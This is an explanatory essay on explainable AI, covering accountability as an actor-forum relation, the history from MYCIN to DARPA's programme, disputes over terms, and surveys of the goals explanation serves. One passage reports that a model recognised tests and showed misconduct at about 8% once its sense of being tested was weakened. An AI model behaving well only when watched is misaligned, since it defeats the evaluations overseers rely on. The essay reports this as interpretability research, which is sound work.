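# Whether explaining AI systems is a research goal in itself or a means to accountability

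## What it means to explain an AI system and to hold someone accountable for it

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops ways to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its current work concerns machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule for turning inputs into outputs from many examples, without a programmer writing the rule. Practitioners call this rule a model. Lenders use models to sort loan applications, parole boards to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and doctors to find tumours in scans. Many authors use "explainability" interchangeably with "interpretability", the study of how a model works and why it behaves as it does.

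People who work on explaining AI systems disagree about why it is worth doing. Some want to understand a trained model as they would any other object of science. Others want explanations because they think someone should be accountable for what an AI system does to people. Still others need explanations to find faults in the system or keep it from doing harm.

### A loan decision

Suppose a lender decides on loans with a score. It takes the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, subtracts 10 for each missed payment on the credit record, and lends to anyone who scores at least 25. An applicant has an income of £30,000 and two recorded missed payments:

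score = 30 − (10 × 2) = 10

The lender refuses. The applicant is what the literature calls the decision subject, the person about whom someone makes an AI-assisted decision.

Explaining this refusal takes no specialist research. The applicant can redo the sum, see that the missed payments cost 20 points, and work out that a clean record would have brought a score of 30 and a loan. (One missed payment would have brought a score of 20, still a refusal.) Models in real use are far less transparent. Size alone can make a model too hard to understand. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect any user to comprehend it, even if they can inspect every weight. Many models are also more complicated than a simple sum.

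### Why trained models are opaque

A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, is a long chain of small calculations. Each one takes numbers from earlier calculations, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a further function to the total. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe how training sets the weights. Developers choose the network's layout, give the weights starting values, and feed in examples whose right answers they know, such as past loans and whether the borrower repaid. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The developers then test the network on examples they held back from training and put it to use if it does well enough.

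Nobody decides at any point in this procedure how much a missed payment should count. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A developer can print out every weight and still not know what the network has learned. One reason is that the parts of a network do not match human categories, and a single unit often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. A model whose workings people cannot follow by inspecting it is called an opaque model or, more commonly, a black box.

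*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes the opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning from two more ordinary reasons for not knowing how a model works. A company or a state may keep its system secret, and a member of the public may lack the technical training to read it. A court could order disclosure, and an expert could help the applicant read what the lender disclosed, but neither would do much about the opacity of machine learning itself.

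Stein and Raidl also separate the opacity of a model's predictions from the opacity of its learning. Developers have full access to the training process but still struggle to explain it, because small differences in the starting weights or the training data can lead to quite different results, and each adjustment affects later ones. They argue that some of this opacity may be irreducible, since removing its sources would change how such systems learn. If they are right, we may be able to explain a particular refusal by a lender's network without ever being able to explain fully how the network came to treat missed payments as it does.

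### Ways of explaining a model

One response is to replace the opaque model with an inherently interpretable one, which people can follow as it stands, such as the loan score or a short decision tree. Some researchers build neural networks with the same aim. A concept bottleneck model, for example, must calculate its output from concepts that people chose in advance, and it loses accuracy if they left out something relevant.

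When an opaque model already exists, researchers mostly use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. One such method, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For the refused applicant, the natural attribution is +30 for income and −20 for missed payments. For an image, the method might highlight the pixels that contributed most. As Barez and colleagues note, such numbers identify the influential inputs but don't explain how the model used them.

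A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one only for cases close to a given case. The best-known method for building one is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. LIME generates many variations on the case, runs them through the complicated model, and fits a simple model to the results, with the closest variations counting most. The simple model's weights are the explanation. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so that a doctor can decide whether to believe the prediction.

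A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the output to change. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) gives an example that happens to fit the loan score exactly: with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, the applicant would have got the loan (45 − 20 = 25). The applicant would also have got it with no missed payments, so a single refusal can have more than one correct counterfactual. The lender's choice of which one to give matters in practice. An applicant who hears about the income may try to earn more and apply again, which the literature calls recourse. One who hears about the missed payments may reply that they never happened and demand that the lender reverse the refusal, which is contestation.

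Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal parts and computations that cause a model's behaviour, and they test their claims by intervening on them. If a network had learned the loan score, they would look for the internal quantity that tracks missed payments, change it, and check that the score moved by 10 points per payment. This approach supports stronger claims than attribution does, although Barez and colleagues describe the work as costly and its results as often incomplete. The community also has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

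Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write out their reasoning before or after an answer. A loan officer could ask such a model why it recommended refusal and get a fluent paragraph back. But the model generates that paragraph as it generates any other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that the paragraph matches the computation that led to the recommendation. Barez and colleagues therefore call for independent validation of models' self-reports. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model does, and it is in question for every post hoc method.

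### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

All of these methods yield statements about a model, whereas accountability concerns people and organisations. The word is used loosely, and Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wanted to find out whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable to anybody, so he needed a definition narrow enough to check against the facts. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or even a journalist.

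In the loan case, the lender is the actor. Suppose the applicant complains to an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints. The lender must then set out how it reached the refusal. The ombudsman can ask why a missed payment costs 10 points, or where the record of the two missed payments came from, and can then find for or against the lender. In many countries an ombudsman cannot impose penalties but can still be very effective in securing redress. This is one reason Bovens uses the word "consequences" rather than the narrower "sanctions".

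He insists that consequences be possible, even if none follow. Without that possibility, the actor is only passing on information. For a similar reason, he denies that transparency amounts to accountability, since a lender could publish its formula on a website without any particular forum scrutinising it. An explanation given only to the applicant seems to fall short in much the same way. The applicant can ask questions and form a judgement, but usually has little power to bring about consequences until a court, a regulator or a newspaper takes up the case.

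Writers on AI have widely adopted this definition. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists developers, deployers, manufacturers and users of AI systems as possible actors, and courts, supervisors and auditors as forums. It does not list the AI system itself as an actor. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) explains that an algorithm cannot be one because, unlike its designers and users, it has no obligations, cannot respond to interrogation and cannot face consequences. Many designers and users are usually involved, so outsiders can hardly tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Johnson compares this to a bridge collapse. Investigators may trace the collapse to one beam, but they then have to ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the designers specified the wrong dimensions, the builders installed it wrongly,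 or somebody let too much weight onto the bridge.

Bridge investigators can settle such questions because engineering has norms for each of those jobs. Johnson finds hardly any such norms for choosing training data or deciding when a model is fit for use. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, uses a version of Bovens's definition in which accountability requires standards for judging the actor, among other things. If one accepts that version, the lack of norms is a serious gap, because an ombudsman might have the lender's whole formula and still have no standard to judge it by. Johnson also has a reservation about Bovens's definition. It describes established practices, in which both sides accept that the actor owes an account, so it applies poorly to a company that denies owing one. She prefers to treat accountability as a practice that can be more or less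 developed, and thinks that public demands for an explanation can help create the obligation to give one.

XAI and Bovens use "explain" for different things. In XAI, people explain a model's output by giving its causes, such as the two missed payments that led to a score of 10. Bovens's actor explains conduct and has to justify it by giving the reasons that make a decision or the use of a model defensible. "Two missed payments lowered the score by 20 points" fully explains why the score was 10, but not why the lender thinks 10 points is a fair deduction for each missed payment, or why it relies on this score at all.

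### Three positions on what explanation is for

One position is that explanation is worth pursuing for the understanding it gives. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, a talk to a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, Bau (2025) recalls that Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky. In Bau's view, neural networks give people a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart, so old questions about thinking, belief and meaning become scientific ones. Bau would pursue these questions "even if there is no practical reason". Someone who agrees would want to know how the lender's network works even if no applicant had ever complained.

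Another position is that explanation is valuable as a means to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that those who apply Bovens's framework to algorithms consider transparency and explainability necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Whether they are necessary is open to dispute. Johnson cites a policy statement by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, that institutions should be responsible for their algorithms' decisions even when a detailed explanation of the results is not feasible. On that principle, the lender could owe the applicant redress for a wrongful refusal even if nobody understood the model.

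Explanation may also serve ends other than accountability, most plainly debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that for one message it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. This gave the developers reason to distrust the classifier and showed them what to repair, without their having to account to any forum. Safety is another end. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes how another AI company, Anthropic, tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misconduct and found none. The model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers weakened its internal representation of being under test, its misconduct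 rate rose to about 8%.

One can hold all three positions at once. The disagreement is about which purpose should come first when they compete for effort, and about what counts as success. More generally, Buchholz argues that the suitable method depends on what needs explaining, to whom and why, and that researchers disagree about methods largely because they have different goals. His scheme also covers Bau's position, since it counts improving someone's understanding as a goal.

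However, people's reasons for doing research are separate from how it should be judged. The DeepMind team accepts curiosity as a motive for exploratory projects, but asks researchers to then validate them on a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. The team learned the need for such tests from its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into separately describable features, and judged progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct that activity. The scores improved, but the team could not say what the improvement meant. It learned far more from practical trials. In one, it predicted that a classifier built on such features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifier mostly did not.

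Researchers can also want explanations for a further purpose but judge them by a test that doesn't measure that purpose. Barez and colleagues describe an "ambitious" school that seeks a complete causal understanding of models, often for the sake of safety, and judges its results by their faithfulness and by whether people can use them to predict what the model will do. Somebody who wants explanations for accountability must also test whether a forum can question the actor better with the explanation than without it. The attribution for the refused loan, +30 and −20, is as faithful as an explanation can be. An ombudsman who has it knows which entry on the credit record to ask about, but still has to find out whether the applicant missed those two payments.

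## How definitions of explainable AI have changed since the 1970s

The term "explainable AI" was in use by 2004, but researchers had been writing programs that could explain their own advice since the early 1970s. What they counted as an explanation depended a good deal on who would ask for it and how that person would use it.

### Expert systems

These early programs were expert systems, which draw conclusions by applying rules specialists supplied. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose drugs. Under one of its rules, if an organism is spherical and Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence, weighted 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

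Whenever MYCIN displayed a question, the doctor could type WHY. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, in which the question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN replies to WHY with the rule it is using. The organism is already known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not come from the hospital, the organism probably belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY gives the larger goal of identifying the organism. HOW works in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to its basis. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism was Gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

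The program could do this because it recorded every goal and every rule it tried, and used templates to translate the rules into English. Its explanations reported the steps it had actually computed, so they raised few of the doubts about faithfulness that post hoc methods raise.

The feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a 1984 chapter by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that an English version would partly justify to a doctor the question the program was asking. A 1973 essay by Anthony Gorry of MIT convinced them that doctors would need to see a program's reasons in medical terms, and explanation became a major part of the research.

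By 1984 the group had five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Its case for persuasion included an argument from accountability, that doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice and so must understand why the advice is appropriate. In Bovens's terms, the group designed the explanation for the actor, who might have to answer to a court, and not for the court itself.

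MYCIN's developers also came to see that the program could cite a rule without being able to show why its conclusion followed from its conditions. This was a serious handicap in teaching, since students do not already know the rules. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, tackled the same problem in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is close to its useful one. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and put their questions to Swartout aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, and some were unsure what its own questions meant. Others wanted to know why its advice was sensible, such as why it recommended a temporary cut in the dose. (The patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.)

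The program could describe its calculations but could not justify them. To explain how it handled high blood calcium, it reported that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added the condition to a list. This described the code accurately but gave a doctor no information about why calcium matters. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had needed the medical reasoning to write the code, but the code could run without it.

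Swartout's solution was to have another program write the advisor and record its own reasoning as it did so. He gave this program medical facts, for example that digitalis and low potassium both make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can set off a dangerous rhythm. He also gave it principles of treatment, for example that a doctor should give less of a drug if a patient's condition makes its harmful effects worse. The program started from the goal of administering digitalis and combined facts with principles until it reached individual instructions. If a doctor asked why the advisor asked for the potassium level, it could then explain how low potassium adds to the danger and why that calls for a lower dose.

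XPLAIN therefore changed what a program had to explain, from the steps it took to the reasons for them. For the loan score, a MYCIN-style replay would report that two missed payments each took off 10 points. Swartout's method would add the lender's evidence about missed payments and the principle used to turn it into a 10-point deduction, which is much closer to what an ombudsman would ask for. But the method works only if someone has reasons to record, and a neural network's weights are set by training rather than chosen by a person.

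### From a training game to the DARPA programme

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) uses the phrase "Explainable AI (XAI)" and describes Full Spectrum Command, a computer game in which US Army officers practised commanding an infantry company. If a player ordered a platoon to clear a building, the game's AI would break that order into tasks for squads, then for smaller teams on each floor and in each room. Soldiers would also react to enemy fire. The player could therefore have trouble seeing any connection between the order and what a soldier did.

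After the mission, the player could replay it, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about the platoon's behaviour. The answers were meant to give an easily understood chain of reasoning from the order to the action. Van Lent's team worried that trainees would otherwise blame the AI for failures caused by their own orders. The explanations were meant to teach, and they also kept responsibility with the person who gave the orders.

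DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US military's research agency, made the term much more prominent. The call describes the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems could produce a trace of their reasoning but were expensive to build and coped badly with the real world. Machine learning worked better, but its models were opaque. DARPA wanted techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new systems. Appropriate trust means relying on a system only where it performs well.

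DARPA used "end user" to mean someone who depends on a system's output. Its examples included an intelligence analyst deciding whether to investigate activity flagged by an algorithm and an operator deciding how to use an autonomous system on future missions. DARPA did not treat the people whose activity the analyst investigates as an audience for explanations.

The four-year programme began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), report that eleven teams built explainable models and interfaces, a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. The teams' three broad strategies were to modify neural networks to learn features people find easier to understand, to use other kinds of model with a clearer structure, and to infer an approximate model from the behaviour of an opaque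 one, as LIME does.

Gunning and Aha say that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" because it wanted people to understand AI systems through effective explanations and was interested in how people explain things to one another. The choice also affected the tests. They write that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps people, although it would be convenient to measure a model's explainability automatically. Researchers therefore planned to compare users who had explanations with users who had partial explanations, no explanations or a conventional opaque system. They would measure the users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance and whether they trusted it appropriately. Finding and correcting the system's errors counted as "extra credit".

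The results were mixed, judging by *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides that Turek, a later manager of the programme, presented in July 2021. About 12,700 people took part in user studies, some 10,800 of them unsupervised, for instance through online crowdwork. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and helped most when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse.

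Some of the benefits did not depend on a user's understanding. One team used an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence, which raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. In another study, radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain an algorithm that detects collapsed lungs became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. That is a success if the aim is to understand the system, but a patient would presumably care more about the diagnosis. Turek also lists regulators, whom the 2016 call had not targeted, among the users of explanations and wants decisions to be "defensible" to them.

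### Disagreement over the word "interpretability"

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counted publications and found that interest in techniques for explaining AI spread among researchers only from 2017. Zachary Lipton had already complained, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton argued that the word covers several distinct properties, which people want for different reasons, including trust, discovering causes and making fair decisions.

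He divides transparency into three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if each input and weight makes sense separately, and algorithmically transparent if people understand how the learning procedure behaves. Anyone can simulate the loan score. If the lender added ten thousand more inputs, each with a sensible meaning, the score would still be decomposable, but no applicant could check it by hand. Two lenders could therefore both truthfully advertise an "interpretable" model even if applicants could check only one of the scores themselves.

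In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability as the ability to give people an explanation, or some other presentation, that they can understand. The definition is deliberately general and does not specify the audience or the purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued separately that people need interpretability when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For example, a lender can measure how often a model predicts repayment correctly, but may be unable to write down everything that would make its lending fair. They therefore recommended tests ranging from trials with experts doing the real task to automated measures that stand in for human judgement.

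In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller objected that XAI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He reviewed work in philosophy and psychology and concluded that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that they expect one or two relevant causes out of many. Explanation is also social, since the explainer fits the answer to what the listener already believes. An applicant who asks why a lender refused a loan rather than granting it would learn little from a complete list of the model's weights. But choosing only a few causes becomes a problem when the parties' interests conflict, as when a lender mentions the applicant's income and leaves out the missed payments.

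Barredo Arrieta and colleagues defined an explainable AI relative to an audience, as one that gives "details or reasons" to make the way it works clear or easy to follow for those people. They started from DARPA's stated goal, but objected that it covered understanding and trust while omitting other purposes, such as fairness and the discovery of causes. They then applied a dictionary definition of "explanation" to models, and added the audience because whether details or reasons make something clear depends on who receives them.

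Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition improves on DARPA's by allowing the audience to be an applicant or a judge as easily as an analyst. But they criticise DARPA for leaving out purposes and name none themselves, saying only that their definition implicitly assumes that clarity will serve various ends. The definition also does not require explanations to be accurate. If the lender's system told the applicant that the refusal was due to their postcode, which the score does not use, the applicant would understand at once, so the false explanation could meet the definition. Elsewhere in the same paper, they associate explainability with an accurate stand-in for the decision-maker, which would exclude the postcode explanation, but they left that condition out of their definition.

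### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) restored the condition in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The report defines an explanation as any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or the process behind it. This definition is deliberately broad, so an explanation can be false or unintelligible. Further principles require the explanation to be understandable to its intended recipients and to correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The system must also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its answer. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

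Under these principles, the postcode story is a meaningful explanation but not an accurate one. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from that of a decision, so a lender could accurately explain a wrongful refusal. They accept that accuracy and ease of understanding can conflict, and that developers and policymakers may need different explanations. They list accountability and explainability as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

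International standards bodies chose narrower wording. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terminology, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. A note to the definition says that this should answer the question "why?" without arguing that the course of action was the best one. The standard thus excludes what Swartout called justification. A 2020 ISO/IEC report on testing AI systems had distinguished explainability, which concerned how a system reached a given result, from interpretability, which it defined as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works.

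Sources disagree on how explainability differs from interpretability. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) associates explainability with *how* a system made a decision, and interpretability with *why* it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) instead uses interpretability for "how" and explainability for "why". A contract or policy that requires one of the two without defining it could lead to quite different disclosures.

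### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Zhong (2026) observes in *GFGE* that some authors still distinguish interpretability from explainability while others treat them as the same, often following the intuitions of their discipline rather than a shared theory. Among people who work on language technology, one usage seems to be growing more common. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 15 interviews with practitioners in industry and academia. In 10 of them, interpretability meant understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any particular output. Explainability was the broader term. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how the whole field uses these terms, but this usage fits mechanistic work on language models, which researchers often call simply "interpretability".

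*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes explainable from interpretable AI differently. Its glossary reserves "explainable AI" for work that approximates an opaque model with a second model or measures the importance of its inputs. "Interpretable AI" means a model whose decision process developers and experts in the relevant field can understand directly. The distinction is partly a criticism, since the paper argues that loose terms have allowed defenders of XAI to sidestep unfavourable evaluations. Under these definitions, a neural network does not become interpretable merely because LIME has listed the words that influenced its output.

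*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) surveyed definitions of XAI and of "explanation", and sorted their keywords by whether they concerned where, why, whom, what or how. In definitions of XAI, "AI" occurred 45 times and "model" 13 times. In definitions of "explanation", "AI" was not among the keywords, and "decision" occurred 10 times. Word counts are a crude guide to what authors care about, but these suggest that the field's name has drawn attention towards the system, while the older word "explanation" keeps attention on the decision.

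### Purposes and audiences

The table compares what the main definitions and statements of purpose include.

| Source | What needs explaining | Audience | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues, on MYCIN | The rules and facts the program used | The user, typically a doctor | Access to the system's knowledge |
| Swartout | Why the program's actions are reasonable | A doctor | Judging whether to rely on the advice |
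| van Lent and colleagues | How an order led to a soldier's behaviour | A trainee | Learning from the mission |
| DARPA | Decisions, strengths and weaknesses | An end user | Understanding, appropriate trust and management |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Left open | Any human | None |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | The model's functioning | Whichever audience one specifies | None |
| Phillips and colleagues | An output or a process | The intended recipient | Varies with the situation |
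| ISO/IEC 22989 | Important factors behind a result | Humans in general | None |
| *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, on interpretable AI | The internal decision process | Developers and domain experts | Direct understanding of the model |

The definition determines what counts as success. Under DARPA's definition, a correct account of a network has little value unless it helps an analyst or operator. Bau, who would study networks even without a practical reason, would find it hard to accept that test. If interpretability instead means knowledge of a model's internals, researchers could succeed completely with the lender's network and leave the applicant no better informed. A definition that leaves out the purpose allows researchers to claim success before anyone has shown that the explanation is useful for anything beyond understanding the model.

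A definition can include an audience without favouring accountability. In Bovens's relation between an actor and a forum, DARPA's end user is on the actor's side, as MYCIN's doctor was. Barredo Arrieta's audience could be a forum, but the definition requires only that the audience understand the model, not that it have the right to ask further questions or judge the answers. Swartout came closest to what a forum needs, because he wanted reasons that a doctor could assess. A lender could satisfy any of the later definitions in the table without explaining why a missed payment should lower a score by 10 points.

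## How surveys of the field classify the goals of explanation

Researchers who leave purpose out of their definition of explainable AI often discuss it at length elsewhere. Surveys of the field gather these purposes from the literature and sort them into lists of four to 29 goals. Accountability is a separate goal in some lists, part of another goal in others, and absent from the rest.

### From four reasons to 29 desiderata

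*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) reviews the literature and reduces the reasons for wanting explanations to four: to justify, control, improve and discover. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, defines each one. An explanation can make a decision easier to justify. It can give people control over a model by exposing flaws and helping them debug it. Researchers can also use it to improve the model's accuracy and efficiency, or to discover unknown relationships and patterns. A lender could have all four reasons. It might want to defend a refusal, find out whether its network counts some missed payments twice, correct any such fault, and learn which other habits predict default.

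Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 publications and found that hardly any fully agreed about goals, but they identified nine goals and matched each to its main audiences. The last column of the table counts the publications they list under each goal, and one publication can count towards several.

| Goal | What people hope to gain | Main audiences | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
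| Informativeness | Information about the model's inner relations and the problem it addresses | All | 111 |
| Transferability | Knowledge of where else the model could work | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Accessibility | A way for non-experts to take part in developing the model | Product owners, managers, people affected | 31 |
| Confidence | Knowledge of how stable and reliable the model is | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
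| Fairness | A way to detect bias and unfair use | People affected, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, people affected | 9 |
| Interactivity | A way for users to adjust the model | Domain experts, people affected | 8 |
| Causality | Relationships to test further for cause and effect | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Knowledge of what private data the model has captured | People affected, regulators | 1 |

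Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that several authors consider trustworthiness the primary aim of explainable AI, yet they list only nine publications under that goal. They list far more under informativeness, mainly because many researchers wanted to extract information about what a model does internally.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) classifies the goals of explanation by who holds them. It draws on more than 100 peer-reviewed publications, found by searching for relevant terms, that present XAI as indispensable for giving people something they want from AI systems. Its table lists 29 of these wants, called "desiderata", from acceptance to verification. Langer and colleagues assign each to one or more of five classes of stakeholder: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In the loan case,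 the loan officer is a user, the applicant is an affected party and the lender is the deployer. Where a publication did not indicate who held a desideratum, Langer and colleagues decided themselves, mostly by common sense.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) is a manifesto that collects the judgements of 19 researchers from fields including philosophy, psychology and computer science. It sorts 27 open problems into nine categories, so it classifies the field's unfinished work rather than its goals. It does state, though, that the prime goal of explanations is to make a model understandable to its stakeholders, and it describes many practical uses. For instance, an explanation can reveal that an image classifier recognises horses by a copyright watermark that often appears on pictures of them.

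More recent work tends to reuse the older lists. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, the 2025 survey of definitions, cites Adadi and Berrada for the common description of XAI as an effort to improve transparency and users' understanding. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts Langer's five classes of stakeholder. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on vision models, selects six primary goals from earlier literature, beginning with trust. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) reviews the literature with generative models in mind and identifies five functions of explainability: understanding a system's rationale, analysing how it transforms its input, identifying key elements, helping to optimise it and ensuring its alignment.

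### Where accountability appears

Accountability is not one of Adadi and Berrada's four reasons, but it could come under "justify", depending on how one reads the word. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) takes justifying to include compliance with the "right to explanation", a much-debated right in European data protection law. On that reading, the lender owes the applicant an account. *Explainability won't save AI*, an article from the US think tank Brookings, gives the example of making sure that a system did not reach its result in error, which the lender could do without telling anybody. The article also presents the four reasons as an engineer's view of XAI, distinct from the views of people who deploy or govern AI.

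Barredo Arrieta and colleagues don't include accountability in their nine goals, but they discuss it in their abstract, their keywords and their account of Responsible AI, a methodology for using AI in organisations "with fairness, model explainability and accountability at its core". They treat accountability as a principle alongside explainability. This doesn't fully explain why it isn't one of the goals, because fairness and privacy are also principles of Responsible AI and are on the list. A regulator could use explanations that meet the nine goals to learn whether the lender's model is fair and stable, but none of the goals concerns holding the lender accountable for the model.

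Langer and colleagues list accountability as a desideratum separate from responsibility and legal compliance. They take it to mean the ability to identify who is to blame for a mistake, which is narrower than Bovens's relation between an actor and a forum. Suppose an explanation shows that the lender refused the loan because a credit agency had recorded two missed payments that never happened. The ombudsman would then know where the mistake arose, but neither the agency nor the lender would yet have had to justify its conduct.

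Their table also lists accountability as a goal only for regulators, while affected parties are said to want fairness, ethical conduct and informed consent. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study that asked people directly, suggests that this division is too simple. Its participants saw explanations as a basis for appeals and as a means of oversight and accountability, for example by exposing discrimination in the screening of job applications. People interviewed for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, had other motives, chiefly checking the AI's predictions and improving their own skills or results. A search of research papers would find such goals only if researchers had written about them.

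Some surveys name accountability as a goal but seem unclear about who is accountable. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) includes it among the reasons for explainability and describes it as making an algorithm "accountable for its actions". Johnson, as we saw, denies that an algorithm can be accountable. A lender could exploit this confusion by offering its model's explanation instead of giving one for its own conduct.

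*Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) compares Adadi and Berrada's reasons with a list by Mittelstadt and colleagues that, unlike theirs, includes accountability. It then regroups the goals under safety, trustworthiness, troubleshooting and knowledge discovery. Accountability falls under safety, which the paper defines as the possibility of using a model under human supervision "in a controllable and accountable way".

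Whether a survey uses the word "accountability" matters less than whether it describes the relation the word refers to. When Longo and colleagues discuss education, they mention accountability only as one of several concerns about high-stakes decisions. Their passage on finance does not use the word but comes much closer to Bovens's definition: a bank that refuses a loan must be able to give the customer a clear reason, and risks penalties from regulators if it cannot.

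| Survey or review | How it reached its categories | Categories | Place of accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adadi and Berrada | Review of the literature | Four reasons | Inside "justify", on some readings |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Review of about 400 publications | Nine goals with audiences | Outside the list, as a principle of Responsible AI |
| *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* | Review of the literature | Reasons such as trust, causality and fair decisions | A goal, but applied to the algorithm |
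| Langer and colleagues | Term search, over 100 publications | 29 desiderata, five classes of stakeholder | A goal, assigned to regulators |
| Longo and colleagues | Joint work by 19 experts | 27 open problems in nine categories | Outside; the categories do not sort goals |
| *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* | Regrouping of earlier lists | Four groups of goals | Inside safety |
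| Dehghani | Literature review for a thesis | Five functions, six stakeholder groups | Outside the functions, as an overall aim |

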